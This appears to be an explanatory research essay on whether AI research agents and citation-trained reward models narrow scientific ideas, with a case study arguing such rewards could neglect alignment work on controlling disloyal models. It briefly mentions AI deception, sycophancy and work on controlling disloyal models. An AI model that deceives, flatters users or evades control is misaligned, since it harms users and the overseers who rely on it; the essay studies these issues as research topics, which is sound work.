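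For one set of starting papers, on neural networks that process graphs, four of the five frameworks proposed a design built on random walks, a technique featured in one of those papers. The task may explain some of this similarity, because an idea that blends five papers will tend to lie between them, so blends vary less than the papers themselves.

The comparison of distances is biased against the agents. Human papers counted as follow-on work even if they cited a starting paper only in passing, as authors often do, so some were probably on quite different subjects. ResearchAgent's ideas also stayed close to the starting papers partly because its prompt included an instruction to focus on one of them.

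People also had an advantage on keywords, because they wrote their papers in or near the year the keywords came from, while the agents could search only earlier literature. But some of the models had probably seen later papers in training, which would have helped the agents. The list contains the most frequent keywords rather than the fastest-growing ones, so it measures coverage of popular subjects more than of new hot topics.

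### Proximity to highly cited papers

AI-generated ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang scored each one by the citations of the 20 most similar human papers in its area. The scores use a logarithmic scale and compare each paper with others from the same area and year. The AI ideas averaged 0.387, compared with 0.492 for later human papers, a difference equivalent to about 10% fewer citations.

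This is the weakest of the four results. The average of 0.387 is below all five frameworks' averages, which range from 0.411 to 0.427, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. Tang and Yang describe the human score as the papers' own citations in one place and as those of similar papers in another. If they used the papers' own citations, the comparison is unfair, because averaging 20 neighbours pulls a score towards the area's average. Similar papers' citations also only weakly predict a paper's success. When Tang and Yang tested the method on human papers, the correlation with actual citations was only 0.155.

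GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the study, did as well as the human papers on this measure, at 0.472 compared with 0.464. But its ideas were the narrowest of any model's, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the corresponding human papers. Budget limits restricted it to 2,400 runs with starting papers from 2022. The other four models were small, so the study is mainly evidence about small models. It provides no evidence that a more capable model would produce a wider range of ideas.

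### Narrow ideas and fashionable ones

Tang and Yang's agents mostly elaborated on the papers they were given, and their ideas covered fewer popular keywords than human papers did. Tang and Yang didn't reward the agents for recognition, but the models might still have favoured fashionable topics because popular subjects presumably appear more often in the text they learned from.

Producing a narrow range of ideas and following fashion are therefore different failures, and one can occur without the other. The zero-shot ideas stayed closest to their starting papers but covered the most keywords. Agent Laboratory's ideas moved furthest away but had the least breadth, so ideas that began from different papers ended up near one another. This may be because its prompt asked which machine learning models and datasets a project would use, whatever the field. Projects on parasites and wastewater could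 then both become machine learning projects.

An agent that stays close to its starting papers could still be useful for a neglected problem. If a developer gave it five papers on controlling disloyal AI models, it would probably propose another control method. An agent biased toward popular subjects might propose a project on jailbreaks instead.

Tang and Yang found that 90.4% of the ideas introduced a method that wasn't in the starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question, so the narrow agent would still need someone to pose the problem first. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. These figures are approximate, since the three language models that checked the labels all agreed on whether the question was new for only 74% of the ideas.

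Models may also fall back on popular subjects when they have little information. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a pilot in which Claude Haiku proposed one research direction for each of 24 researchers. Four of them, two pairs with matching specialities, received proposals about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. This theme is highly cited, and language models tend to suggest it when the description of a researcher is vague. The pilot is small, but it shows how an agent could propose a narrow range of fashionable ideas.

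### The same hypotheses from different companies

A research group might hope to get more varied ideas by using models from several companies. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a test of 12 models from four developers. Each model read recent papers and proposed ten hypotheses extending each paper. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses would score 1, and ten unrelated ones would score 10.

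For 50 materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model had a diversity score of 2.9, and one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6. For 52 biology papers, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1. Using ten models instead of one therefore added the equivalent of less than one distinct hypothesis, perhaps because developers train the models on much the same text.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a thousand ideas could each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. Judging ideas one at a time can't reveal this, so a developer who rewards novelty would need to score the whole set, for example by how much of a subject it covers.

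A wider range of ideas is only valuable if the additional ideas are good. People may produce more varied ideas simply because they produce more bad ones, and several studies have found that ideas people wrote without AI were more diverse but rated lower for creativity or writing quality. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) concludes instead that good human ideas fall in AI's semantic blind spots, and reports that these blind spots persisted across 66 models and when people worked with AI. Both findings could be true, since a varied set of ideas can have a lower average quality and still include the best ones.

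### Scientists who use AI tools

The narrowing of ideas would matter most if it spread to science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for such narrowing in 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The final version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

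They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI methods, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the papers examined. Many used older methods, such as support vector machines and convolutional networks, so the study is mostly not about chatbots or research agents.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The range of topics, however, was smaller among AI papers. To measure it, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers and calculated

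KE = max ‖p_i − c‖

where p_i is the list for paper i, c is the average of all the lists, and KE, the "knowledge extent", is the distance from that average to the furthest paper. For each discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, compared the two extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. The extent of AI papers was typically 4.63% smaller. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine the extent of a sample, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across subjects, gave the same result.

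Hao and colleagues conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but they only compared AI papers with other papers. Because fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, the range of topics across all papers could hardly have changed much.

Papers may also look alike because they share a method. Two medical papers that use convolutional networks to study different diseases will describe the networks in similar words and cite some of the same work. The model that converted papers into numbers was trained partly on citations, so it would probably place the two papers closer together than their subjects justify.

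### Who adopts AI

The career advantages are hard to interpret because scientists choose whether to use AI. Those with more money, data or colleagues may be more productive and more likely to adopt it. Hao and colleagues found that the advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

The method of identifying AI users could produce part of the gap by itself. The career analysis counted scientists as users once they had published any paper that used AI. Suppose AI had no effect on productivity and every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it. A scientist with 30 papers would then have about a 20% chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers about a 2% chance. AI users would appear more productive because productive scientists have more opportunities to become users. If the productivity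 comparison used the same definition, as seems likely, the figure of 3.02 includes some of this effect.

Fashion doesn't seem to explain directly where scientists used AI. Hao and colleagues found almost no relationship between AI adoption and a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. Data availability mattered much more. In ERR Novaator's *Uuring*, an Estonian news report, study co-author James Evans suggests an indirect link, in which scientists build large datasets for popular problems, and those datasets make AI easier to use and attract still more researchers. A neglected problem without a dataset would miss this help even if nobody was biased against it.

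### Studies that found no narrowing

The range of topics in science has been stable in some fields. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the vocabulary of pairs of papers differed, using 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. The average difference barely changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in health and life sciences, especially after 2022, but much of that fall came from standard passages about matters such as licences and authors' roles. Once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, the trend was closer to those in physics and mathematics.

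Computer science has become less varied since 2015, at an almost constant rate. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to the field's concentration on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Human researchers were already narrowing the field years before ChatGPT, so language models can't have started the decline, which may have slowed slightly since 2021.

Individual scientists have broadened their work. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025. Papers also became more evenly spread across more than 3,000 topics, which suggests that scientists were not all moving to the same few fields.

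AI may not have caused this change. Scientists whose recent papers contained more AI-like writing had already worked in more fields before 2023, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues think that broad-minded scientists were more likely to adopt AI and that using it reinforced their habits, though their data can't test the second claim. They also studied a different use of AI from Hao and colleagues. Help with writing or unfamiliar terms may make it easier to change fields, while a method that needs large datasets may keep scientists in fields that have them.

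Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, examined more than a million publications and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. They define creativity as a combination of novelty and citations, so if AI papers are cited more because AI is popular, their creativity scores will also rise. A set of papers can also cover a narrower range of ideas even as each paper combines its sources more unusually.

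AI's effect on the novelty of research may change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes work in well-understood areas cheaper, so scientists do more of it, while only highly capable AI leads them to attempt more novel research.

### Ways to widen the range

More elaborate discussion between agents has had mixed results. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), another survey, describes VirSci, a simulated community of AI scientists whose ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent. VirSci worked best with eight members, half of them varied, and five rounds of discussion, and adding more agents didn't always help. The scores rate each idea separately, so they don't measure whether the ideas were more varied as a set.

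Giving a model examples may make its ideas more alike. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), GPT-4's ideas for new products were less varied than people's, and became slightly less varied when the prompt included sample ideas. If the same is true of research, giving agents starting papers may cause some of the narrowing in their ideas, and developers could compensate by varying those papers.

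Training seems more promising. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained to propose research ideas while sometimes swapping its chosen step for an unfamiliar one. Its ideas covered seven types of research more evenly than the untrained model's, scoring 0.943 compared with 0.738. Without the swaps, the score was 0.099 lower. The model also improved on measures of citations and originality in all 36 subject areas tested, so a developer may not have to give up citations to get variety. But a model can still apply many types of research only to popular subjects.

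Varied ideas are less useful if they no longer suit the people who would carry them out. In the pilot with 24 researchers, proposals written for somebody else seemed about as promising for a researcher's growth as those written for that researcher, but were harder to understand and carry out. Zhicheng Lin of Yonsei University, whose comments ERR Novaator also reports, suggests building better datasets in areas where scientists have seldom used AI. This would make neglected subjects easier to work on without changing the models.

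## Rewarding an AI researcher for citations: Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker

The agents in Tang and Yang's study proposed a narrow range of ideas although nobody rewarded them for popularity. Two systems from 2026 add such a reward. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used its predictions to train another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes a similar generator. Three other models compared its ideas with past papers, weighted by citations, and rated it above both its starting model and a version that had only learned from examples.

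### Where popularity enters the training

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and impact as the total number of citations a paper is likely to receive. To teach it, they collected 2.1 million papers posted on a large preprint website through 2024. They paired papers from the same subject category and about the same date, and kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This left 720,341 training pairs, 83% in physics and 10% in computer science.

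The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 if it doesn't. On 1,000 test pairs, the judge was counted as correct only if it picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the smaller of the two main versions from 58.1% to 77.3% and the larger from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%.

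Scientific Thinker starts from the title and abstract of one "seed" paper and proposes follow-up research. During training it writes eight ideas for each seed, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is its win rate, so one that beats six of the other seven gets 6/7. The seeds were 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025.

Popularity can affect each of these steps. The subject categories are broad, and one covers all of machine learning, so a pair could contain a paper on test-time scaling and one on activation functions. If papers on one topic usually win, the judge can earn its reward by recognising the topic. The generator then starts from papers that already have the community's attention. Its instructions also let it leave the seed paper's subject and introduce entirely new problems, so it can move towards whatever the judge tends to pick.

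The judge openly refers to popularity in its written reasoning. In one published example, it compared a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a paper on formally verified learning methods. It correctly picked the report as the more cited of the two, describing the report's area as trending and the other paper's as niche. Tong and colleagues praise the judge for doing this "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". The choice is much harder to defend as a judgement of which research was better.

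### What the matched tests leave open

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can carry biases between fields and topics, and they tested whether the judge had learned anything beyond these biases. One test set has 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer science professor and come from the same three months and subject categories. Another has 245 pairs of papers from the same categories and year whose titles and abstracts are similar in meaning. On these two sets, the trained judges beat the untrained ones by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

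The judge has therefore probably learned something besides which authors and broad topics are famous. Judges trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics and mathematics, which supports this conclusion because memorising fashionable computing topics would not help there. But language models contain a good deal of information about which subjects are popular in physics before this training, and the computer science pairs could have trained them to use it.

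The two versions gained less on the matched sets than on the main test, where they gained 19.2 and 13.0 points. Recognising topics may be part of the judge's skill, which would explain the difference, but the sets may also differ in difficulty. The topic set is also small, with 245 pairs, so a gain of 8 to 12 points means the judge got 20 to 29 more pairs right.

The topic set also excludes topics on which no paper has received at least 32 citations, because the two papers in each pair had to differ by at least that many.

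Even a large and varied set of matched pairs wouldn't show whether the judge favors hot topics, because both papers in each pair are on the same topic. A judge could rank papers very well within every topic and still put any paper on a hot topic above any paper on a quiet one. To test for this, someone would have to give it pairs of equally good papers on different topics and see which it chose.

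Tong and colleagues didn't measure which topics the generator moved towards either. They asked three large language models which of two ideas would have more citations and took the majority answer. The larger version of Scientific Thinker beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time on this test. In one of the three published examples, about financial reasoning, all three models' responses referred to the idea's fit with current research interests. In the other two, the responses were mostly about how broadly useful the idea was or how easily others could adopt it.

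Such a pull may not require citation training. When the reward came from a model of the same size as the judge but without citation training, the generator still beat its starting version 73.0% of the time. That model presumably already had tendencies in how it judged what gets cited. A developer who removed the citation data but kept a language model as judge might therefore keep much of any bias towards popular topics.

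### Authors who write to be cited

Economists have studied what happens when people, rather than machines, choose topics for citations. Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, imagines researchers who each choose between two topics, X and Y. A researcher would write a paper of quality q_X on one and q_Y on the other, where quality means value to society. The paper's expected citations in each later period are

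citations = M × q

where M is the share of later researchers who work on the same topic. "Partisan" researchers pick the topic on which their paper would be better. "Strategic" researchers pick the one that will bring more citations.

In one of his examples, two-thirds of researchers are better suited to X, and half of all researchers are strategic. Some strategic researchers who would do better work on Y switch to X because more people there could cite them. Their arrival makes X more attractive, and others follow until 75% of researchers are on X, compared with the 67% that would be best for society. At that point, a strategic researcher writes on Y only if the paper would be more than three times as good as the one they would write on X.

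The share working on Y in this example, M_Y, satisfies

M_Y = p × (2/3) × M_Y + (1 − p) × (1/3)

where p is the proportion of researchers who are strategic. The first term counts the strategic researchers who choose Y and the second counts the partisans who do. Solving it gives M_Y = (1 − p)/(3 − 2p). The 50% row below is Olszewski's own case, and the others come from putting different values into his equation.

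| Researchers who choose topics for citations | Researchers working on Y |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |

The distortion is modest when half of researchers ignore citations and severe when almost nobody does. Many human researchers probably do ignore them, since people choose topics out of curiosity, conviction or habit. A system trained only on predicted citations would make every choice strategically. Olszewski also shows that more researchers make the wrong choice when they are about equally good at every topic, since they then lose little by switching. This condition fits a general-purpose language model better than a human specialist.

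The model leaves out a great deal, including the wish to open up new subjects and the way papers build on one another. Olszewski presents many of his results more as food for thought than as definite answers. The model also assumes that a paper's citations grow with the number of people working on its topic. Other kinds of credit work differently, and two philosophers have used them to argue for the opposite conclusion.

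Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit may divide their efforts more sensibly than scientists who only want the truth. Michael Strevens made a related argument in 2003 about the priority rule, by which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem. One method has a 60% chance of working and another has a 20% chance, however many people try them, and those who used a successful method share the credit equally. If all ten choose the better method, each can expect 6% of the credit. Anyone who moves to the other method alone can expect 20%. A second person also gains by moving, but a third doesn't. With two people on the less promising method, the chance that at least one method works is 68% instead of 60%.

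In this example, crowding drives people away because the credit is a fixed prize. Citations have no fixed total, and each newcomer to a topic brings another list of references. Whether researchers spread out or cluster therefore depends largely on which kind of credit they seek. Scientific Thinker's reward, like citations, is not a fixed prize. When comparing its ideas, the judge is told to suppose that both papers appear at the same time, so being first brings no extra reward.

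### How a small preference grows during training

A judge's preference could quickly change what an AI system works on, as an invented example shows. Suppose the system can work on either of two equally good problems, one crowded and one neglected, and at first divides its effort evenly. At each training step it proposes one idea on each problem. A judge trained on citations picks the idea on the crowded problem nine times out of ten, so the win rates are 0.9 and 0.1.

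Suppose also that each step raises the log-odds of choosing the crowded problem (the natural logarithm of its share divided by the other's) by 0.1 times the difference in win rates. That is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. After t steps, the crowded problem's share of the effort is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08t))

The share is 69% after 10 steps, 88% after 25 and 98% after 50, even though the problems are still equally good and nobody has told the system to prefer either.

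A weaker preference leads to the same place more slowly.

| How often the judge picks the crowded problem's idea | Steps until 98% of effort goes to it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50 |
| 75% | 80 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 400 |
| 51% | 2,000 |

Scientific Thinker's groups of eight ideas would slow the shift, because ideas on the same problem also compete with each other. This narrows the gap in win rates to 0.46 in the 90% case, regardless of how the eight are split between the two problems. At the same learning speed, reaching 98% would take about 88 steps.

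Real training is less regular. Updates usually shrink as one option becomes rare, because the system seldom tries it. Developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which could stop the drift before it finished. Tong and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.001 for the generator and 0.03 for the judge, so it probably did little to restrain the generator. The largest uncertainty is the 90% figure, which is invented. Nobody has measured how often a judge of this kind prefers a crowded topic when quality is equal.

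### A neglected alignment problem

The LessWrong post counted nine papers on the control of disloyal models and 286 on red-teaming. Suppose each subject has an early paper and the two are equally good. If all nine control papers cite the early control paper, it gains nine citations. If only one in ten of the red-teaming papers cites the early red-teaming paper, it gains about 29. Citations from elsewhere would add to both figures but probably wouldn't reverse the order.

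These two papers would qualify as a training pair for Scientific Judge if they were in the same category and appeared at about the same time. The gap between them is 20 citations, or 69% of the larger count, and both figures are well above the minimum. The label would mark the control paper as the worse of the two, even if independent experts had preferred it.

The minimum gap of eight citations would also exclude many pairs of control papers. Two with nine and three citations, for example, differ by only six. The judge would therefore get few chances to learn what separates good work on control from bad, and nearly everything it learned about the subject would come from pairs in which the control paper had fewer citations.

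One pair in the test data of Tong and colleagues resembles this case. One paper presents a benchmark for detecting inputs unlike those a model has learned from, which is relevant to safety. The other is an overview of YOLOv11, a popular program for finding objects in images. The larger judge chose the benchmark, giving its new method and data as reasons. The overview had more citations, so the answer counted as wrong and would have earned no reward in training.

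A system rewarded by such a judge would also have trouble discovering its mistake. Once it stopped proposing work on control, the judge would have no ideas on the subject to score, so a better one could never win.

### Forces that could slow the drift

As a topic gets crowded, each newcomer normally gains less. The easiest results are found first, and latecomers' papers may have few later papers to cite them, as happened with COVID-19 research. If a developer rewarded a system for the actual citations its papers received, the drop in citations would eventually push it towards other subjects, but only after several years.

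Once trained, a judge provides no such correction. It evaluates the text it is given, so the thousandth idea about jailbreaks can score as high as the first unless the developer also shows it the earlier ones. The developer could retrain the judge every year on new citations, but that would help only if the people and systems doing the citing favored crowded subjects less than the judge does.

There is some reason to doubt that they would be. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose which papers to cite from real titles and abstracts. The author names were invented, the dates were shuffled and there were no citation counts, so the models were shown no signs of a paper's fame. Every model tested still concentrated its citations far more than chance would, and repeatedly passed over some papers after dozens of opportunities to cite them.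 The experiment doesn't show that the favoured papers were on popular topics, but it suggests that as AI systems write more of the literature, citations could come to reflect preferences that the systems share.

Peer review could reinforce the same tendency. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) models a conference where authors who submit more papers also do more of the reviewing, and reviewers give lower scores to papers far from their own interests. In the model, accepted topics gather around the interests of the most prolific authors. If AI tools let some people submit far more papers than others, those people's topics would gain an advantage unrelated to merit.

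A more practical objection is that people will choose the topics. This is largely true of current systems. Someone has to give Scientific Thinker a seed paper, and a developer could choose one on control. The system would then mostly propose work related to control, but it could still drift towards more fashionable parts of the subject, for example by turning a question about disloyal models into another jailbreak study.

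In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further and let a particular person decide what counts as a good idea. They collected 400 real research requests and generated five ideas for each. Two doctoral students and three language models each rated all 2,000 ideas. For each rater, they trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, then trained a small generator on its predictions. One student preferred the generator trained on their own ratings to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. These results are encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

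Their data also give reason to doubt that a language model can stand in for a person when rating ideas. The reward model trained on one student's ratings correctly ordered about 75% of the other student's pairs of ideas. Those trained on language models' ratings correctly ordered 46% to 67% of the students' pairs, but 76% to 91% of the other language models' pairs. There were only two students, perhaps from the same laboratory, so these results may not hold for people in general. Still, the results mean that the three language models that evaluated Scientific Thinker may have agreed because they have similar preferences.

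Human control over topics is therefore a safeguard, but it protects neglected problems only as far as the people in charge care about them, and those people may pick seeds by citation count, as Tong and colleagues did. The safeguard also weakens as developers give AI systems longer projects and let them decide what to do next, which is one of the main reasons for building an automated researcher.

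Safety research is now fashionable, so a reward for citations might draw AI researchers towards it. That would be a benefit, but most of the extra work would go to the popular parts of the field, and little to subjects with only a handful of papers. Safety could also go out of fashion, and a system trained to seek recognition would then move to other topics along with other researchers.

### Changing the reward

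The most direct remedy is to compare papers only with others on the same topic. In Olszewski's model, dividing citations by the topic's average would remove the distortion, but he thinks a sufficiently fine classification would be impractical, since a paper that combines two topics could belong to either or to a new one. Tong and colleagues suggest improving their pairs by using finer groups of papers, which could be formed with their similarity measure.

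Training the judge only on same-topic pairs wouldn't be enough, because it would still have to rank the generator's eight ideas, which might be on different topics. Without training on such comparisons, it might rely on the original model's assumptions about popular subjects. The developer would also need to compare the generated ideas within a topic, and to lower the minimum citation gap so that topics with few citations supplied some training pairs. Like any topic-normalised score, this would remove the incentive to choose a popular topic, but also the incentive to choose an important one.

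Waiting longer before counting citations would be simpler. Olszewski shows that when the popular topic changes from time to time, giving more weight to later citations leads to better choices, because authors gain less by following the current fashion. A developer could train a judge on the citations that older papers received between their fifth and tenth years. But the judge would then learn from an older literature, and a subject that had been crowded for a decade would keep its advantage.

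Quotas deal with neglect more reliably. The developer reserves a fixed share of the system's effort for problems on a list, whatever the judge's scores. In Olszewski's example, a quota would also attract researchers it doesn't cover. If 10% of researchers must work on Y and the rest chase citations, the share working on Y settles at 25%. The required 10% write later papers that can cite work on Y, which makes the topic worthwhile for another 15%.

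But someone has to write the list and keep it up to date. The system could also meet its quota with poor work, or by describing fashionable work in the vocabulary of a neglected problem. The quota therefore needs its own test of quality, and a judge trained on citations would be least reliable on neglected subjects.

Rewarding measured results avoids the question of recognition. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes AI systems that propose ways of training a model to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The systems earned credit for raising the model's scores on several public safety tests while largely preserving its general abilities. The best methods also worked on a test the systems hadn't used, in longer conversations designed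 to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Starting the automated systems from human ideas didn't improve the results. The comparison probably favors the automated systems, because each person offered a single method while the systems could improve theirs against the tests, and the main result is for the strongest of them. Even so, the scores didn't depend on how many people cite work on deception.

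Rewarding a system for measured results requires a good test, and popularity can affect which problems have one. Researchers build public tests for failures that many of them already study. A problem with nine papers may have no trusted test, in which case the system couldn't start on it. Developing a sound test for a neglected problem might do more to bring automated research to it than any change to a citation-based reward.

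Some alignment work may never have a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of the research are fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for people to check, such as deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. Automated research could then contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone, and these errors would give developers unjustified confidence. For these tasks, a developer may have to choose between expert judgement and a predicted citation count.

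The remedies fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Measured results suit problems with trusted tests, and quotas with expert ratings suit important problems that lack such tests. Comparing the remaining ideas within each topic could then rank them without rewarding the system for choosing a popular topic.

### An experiment on where the generator goes

An easy first check would use existing models. Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Thinker on 400 seed papers and compared its ideas with those of its untrained version. Someone could sort both sets of ideas by topic and see whether the trained model's ideas were on more crowded topics. With 400 ideas from each model, if a topic made up a tenth of the ideas, its share would typically differ between the models by about two percentage points by chance, so only differences of four points or more would be convincing. All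 the seed papers were highly cited, however, so this check couldn't show whether the system abandons neglected problems.

A full experiment would train four copies of the same generator that differed only in their reward. One would learn from a judge trained on ordinary citation pairs and another from a judge trained on topic-matched pairs. A third would learn from the judge before any citation training, to measure how much of any drift comes from tendencies already present in language models. A fourth would receive random rewards, because training can change a model's choices even when the reward contains no information.

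The seeds should include equal numbers of papers from crowded and neglected topics. Before training, experts who can't see citation counts should rate the seeds so that the two groups can be matched for quality. Half of the prompts should contain no seed and ask for the most valuable project in AI alignment, since a system with a free choice has the most room to drift.

The main outcome would be the change in each topic's share of the ideas from before to after training. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting science, defines a similar quantity for published papers as a topic's share in a later period minus its share in an earlier one. If the argument is right, the change should be larger for topics that were growing quickly when the judge's training data ended, and largest with the ordinary citation judge.

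With 2,000 ideas per model, a fall in a neglected topic's share from 10% to 5% would be about six times the typical chance variation. The researchers would still need to repeat each training run several times, because two runs with the same reward can produce different results. They could also save the model at regular intervals to see whether its choices follow a curve like the one in the invented example or level off early.

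Experts would then rate the ideas for quality and importance without knowing which model wrote them. A move towards crowded topics would do no harm if the ideas there were better, but it would confirm the concern if the experts rated the abandoned ideas as highly as their replacements. The case against citation rewards in particular would be much weaker if the shares hardly changed, or if the untrained judge produced as much drift as the one trained on citations.
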